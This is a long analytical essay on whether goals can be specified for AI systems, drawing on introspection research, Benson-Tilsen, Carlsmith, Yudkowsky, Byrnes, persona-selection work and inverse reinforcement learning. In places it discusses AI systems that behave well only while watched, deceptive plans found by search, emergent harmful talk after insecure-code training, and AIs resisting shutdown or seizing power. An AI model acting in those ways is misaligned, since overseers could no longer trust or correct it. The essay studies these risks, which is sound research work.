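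In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the related pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but the number who agreed for each target word didn't match the number actually influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 people who learned the pair say "Tide", and so do 10 out of 100 who didn't. The pair presumably influenced about 10 people, so if 15 credit it, the ratio of claimed to actual influence is 150%. Across the eight target words, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244%.

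People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

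The psychologists proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, using theories of behaviour they share with everyone around them. If so, outsiders should give the same answers. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on a job applicant and judge her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants then said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

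| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants and outsiders were both right about the intelligence judgement, where everybody knows what ought to count, but wrong in similar ways about the other judgements. These correlations are rough because there were only five details to compare. Critics later reanalysed the data and argued that participants did have some access to their own thinking, and that the original statistical tests were unsuitable.

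Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Even so, the shoppers' stated reasons can't explain why they preferred one of four identical pairs. According to Wilson and Dunn's later review, *Self-Knowledge*, people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they try to block out unwelcome thoughts.

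Outsiders' mistakes are also a problem for simulation theory. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Others who only read about the experiments predicted that bystanders would make no difference, either to themselves or to anyone else. If they had run their own decision-making on the situation, as the theory claims, they should have predicted the effect. A defender of the theory can answer that reading about a crowd is too different from standing in one, so the simulation started from the wrong inputs. Either way, people shared a disposition that they didn't know about and couldn't use to predict each other.

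The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a test that can detect errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% by any measure. Even when the two faces looked very different and participants had unlimited time to choose, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

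Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found the explanations for switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Some participants named a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results from switching jams and teas after shoppers had tasted or smelled them. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit.

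These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, though the original choice may still have had reasons. Little depended on that choice, and people may look more carefully when they choose a house. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusions about the mechanism, but they warn scientists against modelling their concept of intention too closely on common sense.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts a different kind of self-knowledge. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross errors about what they are experiencing at the moment, even after careful reflection. If introspection were reliable, he reasons, people could describe their current experience correctly and in detail, but they usually can't. Many would hesitate to say whether joy is entirely a bodily feeling, or how much of what they see is clear at any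 one time. Philosophers who have thought hard about it also disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the images and feelings that come with it, so some of them must be wrong about their own experience unless their minds are very different.

Schwitzgebel's argument leaves much ordinary self-knowledge intact, since a woman can be wrong about what joy feels like and still know that she went to the party to see her sister. It is a stronger objection to the idea that we can learn what wanting is through introspection.

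### When self-reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately on what influenced them when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger, for example, will know why they dislike the stranger. People who follow explicit rules and get regular feedback, such as a mechanic deciding whether a car's fault is in the ignition or the carburettor, should also do well. Reports should get worse as time passes. Nisbett and Wilson also granted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They denied only that people can observe the processes that produce their attention, feelings and plans.

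*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply to the stocking study, argues that even this denial goes too far. It says that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision, whereas introspection is properly about the deciding itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the weave and settled on the last pair, without knowing why that pair seemed best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help a specifier, who needs to know the causes.

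Better evidence for self-knowledge comes from a test that Nisbett and Wilson themselves proposed. They said people should count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than outsiders do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in a project involving 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the weights participants had really used by fitting mathematical models to their choices.

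For each person, the researchers correlated the reported weights with the estimated ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some participants had used only one attribute, which made it easy to score close to 1, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Outsiders who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse than the participant. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't see.

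Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Their reports of using mental shortcuts, such as considering just the most important attribute, were only loosely related to the shortcuts the models detected. Only 40% of them chose as a classical agent would, by weighing every attribute and adding up the results.

The experiment came close to the favourable conditions that Nisbett and Wilson described, since participants could see all nine attributes and each was a sensible thing to care about. But Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't explain why participants did better than the outsiders, and their most pessimistic statements now look too strong. People can often say what mattered to them in a choice, but they can know that they care more about size than traffic without knowing how a mind comes to care about either or how it acts on that concern.

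### What we expect of someone who wants something

Most of what people know about wanting is reflected in what they expect of each other. In August 2023 Benson-Tilsen listed what we normally infer when a person deeply wants something. Suppose a gardener really wants her employer's plants to thrive. The plants will probably thrive, unless this is very difficult or requires great sacrifice. If she doesn't know how to treat a fungus, she will find out, and use what she learns to help the plants without harming other things people care about. If told to "keep them wet", she will realise that this doesn't apply to the cacti. She won't overfeed the plants to get the largest possible leaves, or only pretend to care until her employer goes on holiday. She will object if a builder plans to block their light. Her employer expects all this to remain true as she learns and changes, partly because the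 gardener would notice if she started to care less and would try to correct it.

Sometimes one person can also get another to want something in this full sense. If a specifier could do the same with an agent, little more would be needed. But Benson-Tilsen points out that using the word "want" involves several assumptions, including that all these features can exist together, that what someone wants can be specified, and that wanting is a single thing worth studying. He considers these assumptions dubious even for humans.

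His catalogue of human wants shows why. Someone can want the highest possible status and also want to spend time with people of higher status, but they can't have both. A person who wants to express themselves through art has to work out what that means as they go along. A child may long for a toy and throw it aside a minute after getting it. Some people want to avoid company and wish they didn't. A supporter of parliamentary government may care more about how a budget is decided than about what is in it. Wants also often leave most questions open. Someone who values free speech needn't have any opinion about what happens to the Andromeda galaxy next century, whereas a classical agent's utility function has to rank every outcome.

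This makes it hard to know what to ask an agent to do, even when people are honest about what they want. An exact record of their wants would contain contradictions, unfinished thoughts, and things they would regret getting. Benson-Tilsen concludes that human wants are provisional and that an agent serving them must therefore remain open to correction.

The same variety makes it risky to assume that an agent wants things in the way the gardener does. Most chess players try to win by making good moves, even though bribing or drugging the opponent might work better. Someone looking for food usually treats it as one concern among many, and stops before the search ruins the rest of their life. This restraint comes from the person's other wants and their sense of what the goal is for, rather than from the goal itself, and people with an obsession can lose it. A machine could pursue a goal as persistently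 and ingeniously as a person does, without any of this restraint.

The greenhouse controller that follows its camera's count is like this. Someone who had only seen it watering might say that it "wants healthy plants", and would be surprised by the dye. The same inference about a human gardener would usually be safe. Benson-Tilsen warns that a system can have some of the familiar features of wanting without having the rest. He still thinks the everyday idea is a useful source of hypotheses, which suggests checking separately whether each thing we expect of the gardener is also true of a machine.

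### What a designer has to supply

The owner's instructions to the gardener can be short because the gardener supplies nearly everything that gives them their meaning. A gene likewise contains only a small part of what makes it work. In Benson-Tilsen's example, a human gene spliced into a mouse embryo can do much of what it does in a human, because the mouse's cells make a protein from it and use the protein as the body develops. If the same stretch of DNA is put into a laboratory machine that copies DNA, the machine will only copy it.

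Teaching relies on shared machinery in the same way. Suppose a child waters a cactus every day and her father tells her that it comes from the desert. She will probably stop, and may water other cacti less too. Her father doesn't know how her mind gets from his remark to her new behaviour, but he can predict the behaviour because his own mind would do much the same. If she misunderstands him, he can usually guess how. Because she was already disposed to learn that lesson from that remark, he can change what she does, and perhaps what she cares about, by adding very little to her mind.

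A designer has to provide the mind that interprets an instruction as well as the instruction itself. Training may produce some of the necessary machinery, so the designer needn't write it all by hand, and an agent may not need everything a human mind has. But the designer can't assume that the agent will fill in what an instruction leaves unsaid, as a gardener or a child would, and can't find out by introspection what would make it do so. Because people are familiar with wanting, they can foresee what a want will lead to in a mind that already works much like their own. To build such a mind, or to tell whether training has produced one, a designer needs to know what makes it work that way.

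## Does a mind have to work like ours for us to set its goals?

An artificial mind may lack the machinery that people share. In January 2023 Benson-Tilsen turned this worry into a dilemma about the first AI that can do almost any task, including long ones, at least as well as a competent person. If it works internally as people do, he argued, people can probably make it far more capable very quickly. If it doesn't, they will struggle to understand what it is trying to do, and therefore to give it the intentions they want.

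He uses "working like a human" to mean sharing most of the generators of general human ability. An AI could share these without getting angry, growing old or being slow at arithmetic. It could also have all our well-known biases and still lack the generators. He grants that likeness comes in degrees and has many dimensions, so a real system may work like a human in some ways and not in others.

### An AI that shares our generators

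Benson-Tilsen gives two main reasons why a human-like mind running on computers would be easy to improve. One is that ideas become more useful when combined with other ideas. If any two can combine, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so a mind with twice as many ideas has about four times as many pairs to try. People already pool their ideas by talking and publishing, but this is slow and loses a lot. A digital mind might be able to use the best thoughts of ten thousand others as if they were its own.

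The other reason is that people die. Some skills, such as choosing which large line of research to pursue, give useful feedback only over decades, so nobody gets many attempts. A mind that didn't age could keep learning from the results.

Benson-Tilsen only suspects that this leads to a fast takeoff, a rapid rise in ability far beyond the human level, and he expects one anyway. Counting pairs of ideas doesn't predict how fast ability will grow, because most pairs are worthless and somebody has to find the good ones. But even slower growth would cause trouble for someone specifying an AI's goals. If they understand the AI because it resembles them, they could soon be dealing with a mind that has thousands of copies and centuries of experience, which no human has ever had.

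### An AI that doesn't share them

People understand each other through shared context, and they would share much less of it with an AI whose generators were different. Something in the AI that looked like the thought "protect the plants" might lead to conclusions that no human version of it would. People would then have to rely on what they had seen the AI do, and Benson-Tilsen thinks generalisations from behaviour alone tend to be shallow.

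They also tend to fail when a generator is put to a new kind of use, which he calls a context shift. Suppose an AI has kept pests off a greenhouse's orchids for two years, using a process with no human counterpart, and the owner knows its habits well. The owner then lets it redesign the building, and the same process starts to influence the airflow, the staff rota and the rules about who may come in. Nothing the owner has seen shows whether the AI will treat visitors as guests or as carriers of pests.

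Benson-Tilsen thinks a mind probably has to go through many such shifts to become powerful. People could try to study its generators until they could explain them outright. But people have made slow progress in explaining their own generators, even though they can use them, and they would have less access to those of a foreign mind.

Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. Familiarity with an AI's behaviour may be enough if its circumstances never change much, or if people share the generator in question. Some features of thought, such as those involved in law, negotiation and proof, may also be the same whatever produces them. A human could check an alien mathematician's proof without knowing how the alien found it. A standard of good behaviour that worked like this would be very useful, but he doesn't see how to specify one for a growing mind without understanding its generators.

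He also wonders whether a system that people can't understand or align might still be safe, and useful enough to get them through the most dangerous period. He isn't sure that anything can have large effects on the world without trying to do something.

### How different could minds be?

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman urged researchers to explore a space of possible minds with many divisions in it, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of this space. He warned that people who have only met human minds will mistake human features for features that every mind must have.

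We can't infer from the size of the space of possible minds which part of it an AI will come from. Engineers don't pick designs at random, and copying the brain or training on human writing might each produce an unusually human-like mind. Yudkowsky's warning is more useful as a check on assumptions. Few researchers expect an AI to feel fear just because people do. It is easier to assume that an AI will make a rough plan and then refine it, but Benson-Tilsen points out that this is also a guess based on humans. He thinks such abstract guesses are less likely to be wrong than guesses about emotions, but more likely to be wrong than they seem.

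In November 2022 he asked whether there are "cognitive realms", ways of thinking that could each grow without limit but differ fundamentally from one another. Minds in different realms would think differently about everything, so mathematics and gardening, which one mind can think about, are not separate realms.

A very different realm might resemble evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without having beliefs about them. A stretch of DNA may suit an animal to the cold, but it doesn't seem to represent the fact that the weather is cold. A mind that worked like this might deal effectively with wilted plants without believing that they had wilted, and a researcher who looked for that belief wouldn't find it. Benson-Tilsen calls the essay especially speculative and says he doesn't know whether realms exist.

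A commenter who works on the mathematical theory of learning suggested treating minds as learning algorithms. These can differ in their task, meaning what they learn, what feedback they get and what counts as success. They can also differ in which hypotheses they can consider and the probability they initially assign to each. The commenter thought differences in task may not last, because many kinds of agent might revise themselves into the same kind. Nobody knows whether there is a universal format into which every efficient learner's hypotheses could be efficiently translated.

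The commenter argued that people need to worry about only one realm anyway. The brain's format is arguably good enough for superintelligence, and any format people invent is plausibly no more powerful, because they had to be able to think of it. This is somewhat reassuring about the learning algorithms people design. It is less reassuring about what those algorithms learn, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out every step of a program without understanding what the program is for.

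### Is good enough behaviour enough?

Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives can be quite strange and still be safe. Unlike Benson-Tilsen, he uses "human-like" to mean that motives are built out of human concepts. If a machine wanted as many paperclips as possible and understood paperclips as we do, its motives would be human-like in his sense, even though no person wants that and the machine's generators might be nothing like ours.

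Carlsmith is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads them as arguing that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn high rewards, that the world such an AI would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could bring it about. Carlsmith accepts that even a slightly wrong ranking of long-term outcomes could lead to a worthless world if an AI optimised for it hard enough. But he doesn't think developers need to build an AI that they would trust to run the universe. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

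A refusal of this kind is about the action itself. An honest person won't tell a lie now, even if telling the truth means they will predictably tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks a motive like this can be slightly wrong without causing a disaster, and compares it to an image classifier. A classifier can get a deliberately altered picture wrong when no person would, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way we do. But it can still reliably recognise cats in ordinary photographs unlike those it was trained on.

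Carlsmith then imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it is honest, the second may be safe too, as long as it doesn't meet a case where the difference is dangerous. Two people can disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases, and we don't conclude that one of them will betray us. Carlsmith says the book mostly shows that an AI with alien motives will do something strange in some situation, but it would need to show that the AI will try to take power in a situation it actually faces.

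The comparison with classifiers is weakest when an AI searches through many options. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one deceptive plan in every 10,000 plans. An AI that considers a handful of plans will rarely come across one. An AI that searches a million plans for the most profitable will come across about 100, and if deception is profitable, the plan it picks may well be one of them. Carlsmith discusses this under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest problems for his approach. He points out that human-like honesty has the same problem, since people can mislead each other without telling a lie. Even so, any mismatch between schmonesty and honesty could add more loopholes.

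His answer relies partly on limiting what the AI can do. Developers would make an AI more capable only while it had no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. In effect, they would be trying to meet Benson-Tilsen's exception for an AI whose circumstances don't change much. An image classifier meets it easily because its concept of a cat never changes, but the exception will be much harder to meet for an AI that does original research or improves its own design.

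Carlsmith makes his case mainly for AIs of intermediate ability. Part of his evidence is that the assistants of 2025 behaved fairly well in situations they hadn't been trained for, but this is weaker evidence about systems with more power and freedom. He concedes that alien motives would make an AI harder to predict, and says people should try "extremely hard" not to bet on controlling a superintelligence that has them. He has shown that alien motives alone don't imply disaster, but someone setting an AI's goals would still be better off if people could understand its motives.

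### Why do children learn not to steal?

Parents often succeed in passing on a motive. Most children grow up at least somewhat unwilling to steal, even when nobody would find out. Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed why in an online conversation that followed a series of debates from late 2021. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, said that a child punished for stealing could learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught stealing". He asked why an AI shouldn't learn "don't steal", as most children do, and whether engineers could copy whatever leads children to learn it.

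Yudkowsky answered by comparing upbringing to the cold weather that makes some animals grow thicker coats. The instructions for making a coat are in the animal, and another species left out in the cold may not grow one. Growing a coat in response to cold takes more built-in machinery than growing one regardless of the weather. He thinks upbringing similarly assembles children's morality from parts that evolution has already supplied.

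Empathy may be one such part. Yudkowsky thinks people predict each other by simulating each other's minds, and that evolution needed only a small addition to make them feel some of what they imagine. That is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their foot. The addition was useful because people who know what others would like are better at doing them favours.

He also estimated how much room the genome has for such parts. Each of its 3 billion base pairs can take one of four forms, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 750 megabytes. If 90% of this is junk and a tenth of the rest wires up the brain, about 7.5 megabytes of instructions produce a brain with 100 trillion connections. Evolution had to fit everything innate into that space, one random mutation at a time, so it built new instincts out of old machinery. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's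 weights, doesn't have these restrictions. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason why it should arrive at the same instincts, even if it could train a network on everything a child sees.

Alexander suggested another explanation for why children don't steal. Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so a child who tries the rule "don't steal if you'll get caught" keeps getting caught. "Never steal" works better, so the child settles on it and never tests it again. This explanation doesn't require any moral instinct, and it might apply to an AI too.

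Yudkowsky replied that experimental psychology shows people aren't blank slates. For example, people do badly at testing an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but much better at a problem with the same logic that involves catching cheats. He also cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human being, but that is a poor experiment because so much else was happening there. The puzzles suggest people have a special ability to spot cheats, but that doesn't show they need a special instinct to dislike stealing. Alexander's explanation could still be part of the truth, but it works only if the learner nearly always gets caught. An AI that sometimes got away with cheating in training might learn the other rule.

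They also disagreed about how much it would help to understand the human case. Alexander hoped that engineers could find out how evolution implemented morality and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky thought he already understood why children learn "don't steal". He thought this didn't solve his problem, because nobody could produce the human design with anything like current training methods. Alexander came to see that he had been conflating evolution with childhood learning. The two happen at different times and by different algorithms, whereas AI training does both jobs at once.

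### Building in human social drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, wants to write some of the missing parts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines somebody has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a machine on the same principles. It learns a model of the world and learns which plans are worth pursuing, guided by a reward function that programmers write. So far the machine is a "ruthless sociopath", and its programmers ask him what the reward function should be.

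Byrnes says humans also have a reward function, made up of innate drives such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He thinks two of these drives produce much of human kindness. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. The other, Approval Reward, does the same when the friend's feelings are about you, so you want them to like you and give you credit. In an AI, he would leave out the reverse drives that people feel towards enemies, along with teenage angst and bloodlust.

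Sympathy Reward wouldn't be safe by itself, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward counteracts this. People absorb the standards of those they admire and learn to take pride in being honest or respecting others' wishes. They may even care how they would look to a cartoon character, which gives them no reason to manipulate anybody because the character doesn't exist.

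Neuroscience hasn't yet explained how the brain produces these drives, and Byrnes describes his own proposed circuit as a sketch. The main puzzle is how genes can make a person care about something the brain has yet to learn. Nobody is born with the thought "Bob is pleased with me". When the thought develops, it is one unlabelled pattern of brain activity among a huge number, and innate circuits have to respond to it differently from "Bob is pleased with his lunch". Byrnes thinks innate sensitivity to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch helps the brain pick out other people. Even if the circuit were confirmed, engineers would still have to write a version for a machine, and he says it is an unsolved problem what code would lead to good social motives.

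A good upbringing wouldn't make up for missing drives. The earlier post *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough. The right drives might not be enough either, because the AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed. It might care about too few things and treat people the way people treat bacteria, or care about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

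Byrnes also worries that human decency may depend on a balance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might know that it would never get caught, and then nothing would restrain it. In a dialogue he wrote about this, a pessimist says that people with unchecked power start behaving badly. An optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that pride in one's principles can keep a person decent when no one is watching. This is the same question Alexander asked about the child, and human examples don't settle it, because no human has had as much power over others as a superintelligence would.

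Byrnes tentatively favours an AI that resembles a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd. He thinks such people often take pride in getting things right because they love a subject, and that love has gradually become part of how they see themselves. That kind of pride may depend less on other people's approval than pride in whatever the popular children admire does.

Byrnes's plan would give designers a mind they could partly understand from the inside, but would also bring the rapid growth that Benson-Tilsen predicts for human-like AI. Byrnes assumes his machine would be cheap to run and easy to make much more powerful, and that other groups would build their own within a year or two. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the least hopeless plan.

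### Characters learned from human writing

Language models might become human-like even if nobody builds human drives into them. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to keep track of what the characters believe and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On their view, it makes sense to discuss what the Assistant wants, even if the same question makes no sense for the network.

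*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything a speaker writes. A person may be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona, because their character and situation together predict what they will do.

The persona account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. This would explain why models that developers trained to slip security holes into code also started talking about harming people. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. In another case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret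 goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". That is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged it.

If this is right, a network whose generators are nothing like ours could still produce a character that people understand. A specifier could then predict the Assistant much as they would predict a person, as long as the network portrayed it faithfully. Benson-Tilsen's worry about changing circumstances would still apply to the network, and also to the character when it had to do things that no character in the training text had done, such as working alongside thousands of copies of itself.

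*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can detect emotional content as well in base models as in models trained to follow instructions. This supports the claim that representations of emotion come from pretraining. But a network needs to represent fear to predict a frightened character, so the result doesn't show what motivates the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that only post-trained models can recognise when they are producing a text themselves. So the Assistant seems to be more than just one character among many, and post-training may add something to it as well as select it.

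Assistants also make some very unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limits, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, since human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as a failed attempt to portray the character. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the account, but they don't know whether the network has any such purposes of its own. They also warn that researchers may be finding mostly human-like representations because those are the easiest to find.

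The persona account partly answers Yudkowsky. A language model lacks the moral faculties that people inherit, but it learns from an enormous amount of their writing, so it can represent someone who refuses to steal. It can also represent someone who refuses only while others are watching, since novels and court reports describe many such people. If developers check all of the Assistant's work during training, both characters will give the same answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds the worry that the Assistant is a mix of many speakers, with values that nobody intended. It proposes training a persona from the start of pretraining, while Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about AIs that behave admirably. Either method might make the honest character more likely, but developers would still need a way to find out which character they had trained.

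## Can an agent's goals be inferred from what it does?

People often learn what someone wants by watching them. A gardener who gets up at night to close the greenhouse vents before a frost evidently cares about the plants, whatever she says. If machines' goals were as easy to infer from their behavior, someone could train a system, watch what it does, and learn its goal without understanding how it works.

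### Interpreting an agent as rational

In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a linguist could come to understand a speaker whose language nobody else knew, a task he called radical interpretation. The linguist has to work out what the speaker believes and what their words mean at the same time, because each depends on the other. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean "it is raining", but only if the speaker believes that it is. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which tells the linguist to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and fit together. He thought this assumption was necessary because, if we interpreted a creature's beliefs as mostly false and incoherent, we would have no reason to say it had beliefs at all.

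David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes and wants. He answered that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of most of his behaviour, and should be roughly those we would have had if we had lived his life. This test is stricter than Davidson's, because the agent's desires must be reasonable by our standards as well as its beliefs. The test is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody can say what they would want after being trained on trillions of tokens.

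Daniel Dennett's account assumes the least about an agent's inner workings. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can predict a chess program's moves in this way without reading its code. For Dennett, having a goal just means being reliably predictable by this method. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they have any such belief.

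All three philosophers assume that the agent is largely rational, and it is hard to see how they could avoid this. Suppose a woman waters her cactus every day until it dies. We say that she loved it and didn't know that so much water would kill it, but she would have done the same if she had hated it and did know.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic inverse method in 2000. The observer knows what each action leads to and what the agent does in each situation, assumes that the agent chooses optimally, and searches for reward functions that would make those choices optimal.

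Any behaviour is consistent with many rewards. In the building with no dye, for example, the greenhouse controller always waters. A reward for healthy plants would explain this, and so would a reward for a high camera count, for using up water or for the sound of the pump. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because watering is then as good as anything else. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't tell us whether the controller's goal is healthy plants or the sound of the pump.

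Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. Experiments can remove some of the rest, as when somebody brings in a bottle of dye to see what the controller does. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an observer who can design the agent's surroundings can in principle identify its goal this way, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, chooses optimally, and carries its goal perfectly into each new setting. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

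### A controller that gets everything backwards

Experiments help much less if the agent might not be rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. For the controller that always waters, at least three accounts fit:

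| How it plans | What it is rewarded for | Expected reward from watering | Expected reward from doing nothing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest expected reward | 1 for each healthy plant | 9 | 4 | Waters |
| Picks the action with the lowest expected reward | −1 for each healthy plant | −9 | −4 | Waters |
| Waters out of habit, whatever the reward | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Waters |

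The controller in the second row wants the plants to be sick, and always chooses the action it expects to serve that goal worst. Adding dyeing as an option doesn't distinguish it from the first controller. Dyeing leaves two healthy plants, so the first controller scores it 2 and the second scores it −2, and both still choose to water. The reversed goal and the reversed way of choosing cancel out in every possible situation. The third account also still fits, as long as the "habit" covers what the controller would do in each new case.

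The difference matters when someone builds a more capable machine to help the controller get what it wants. On the first account the helper should look after the plants, on the second it should kill them, and on the third it has no reason to do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even someone who knew what an agent would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

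Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the second account, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Running a planner on a reward reproduces the behaviour, so no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The habit account is little more than that description with "reward: none" added, so it is about as short as an account can be. The backwards account is the sensible one with two minus signs in it, and which of those two is a few characters shorter depends on the programming language.

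For human beings, simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. A sensible account of a person has to include which of their actions are mistakes, and how big those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias needs those details and a standard for what the person should have paid. Such standards differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind about them. The habit account only records what the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible account to be longer, but they offer this as a conjecture, with an informal argument.

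### Which assumptions settle the matter?

Observers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no amount of watching could establish. A common one is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random but usually choose better actions over worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected reward. A controller that wants healthy plants then waters with probability

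e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁴) ≈ 0.993,

while one that wants sick plants waters with probability 0.007. Seeing the controller water the plants once favours the first account by about 148 to 1. The observation is informative only because we have assumed that agents tend to get what they want, which is Davidson's charity in mathematical form.

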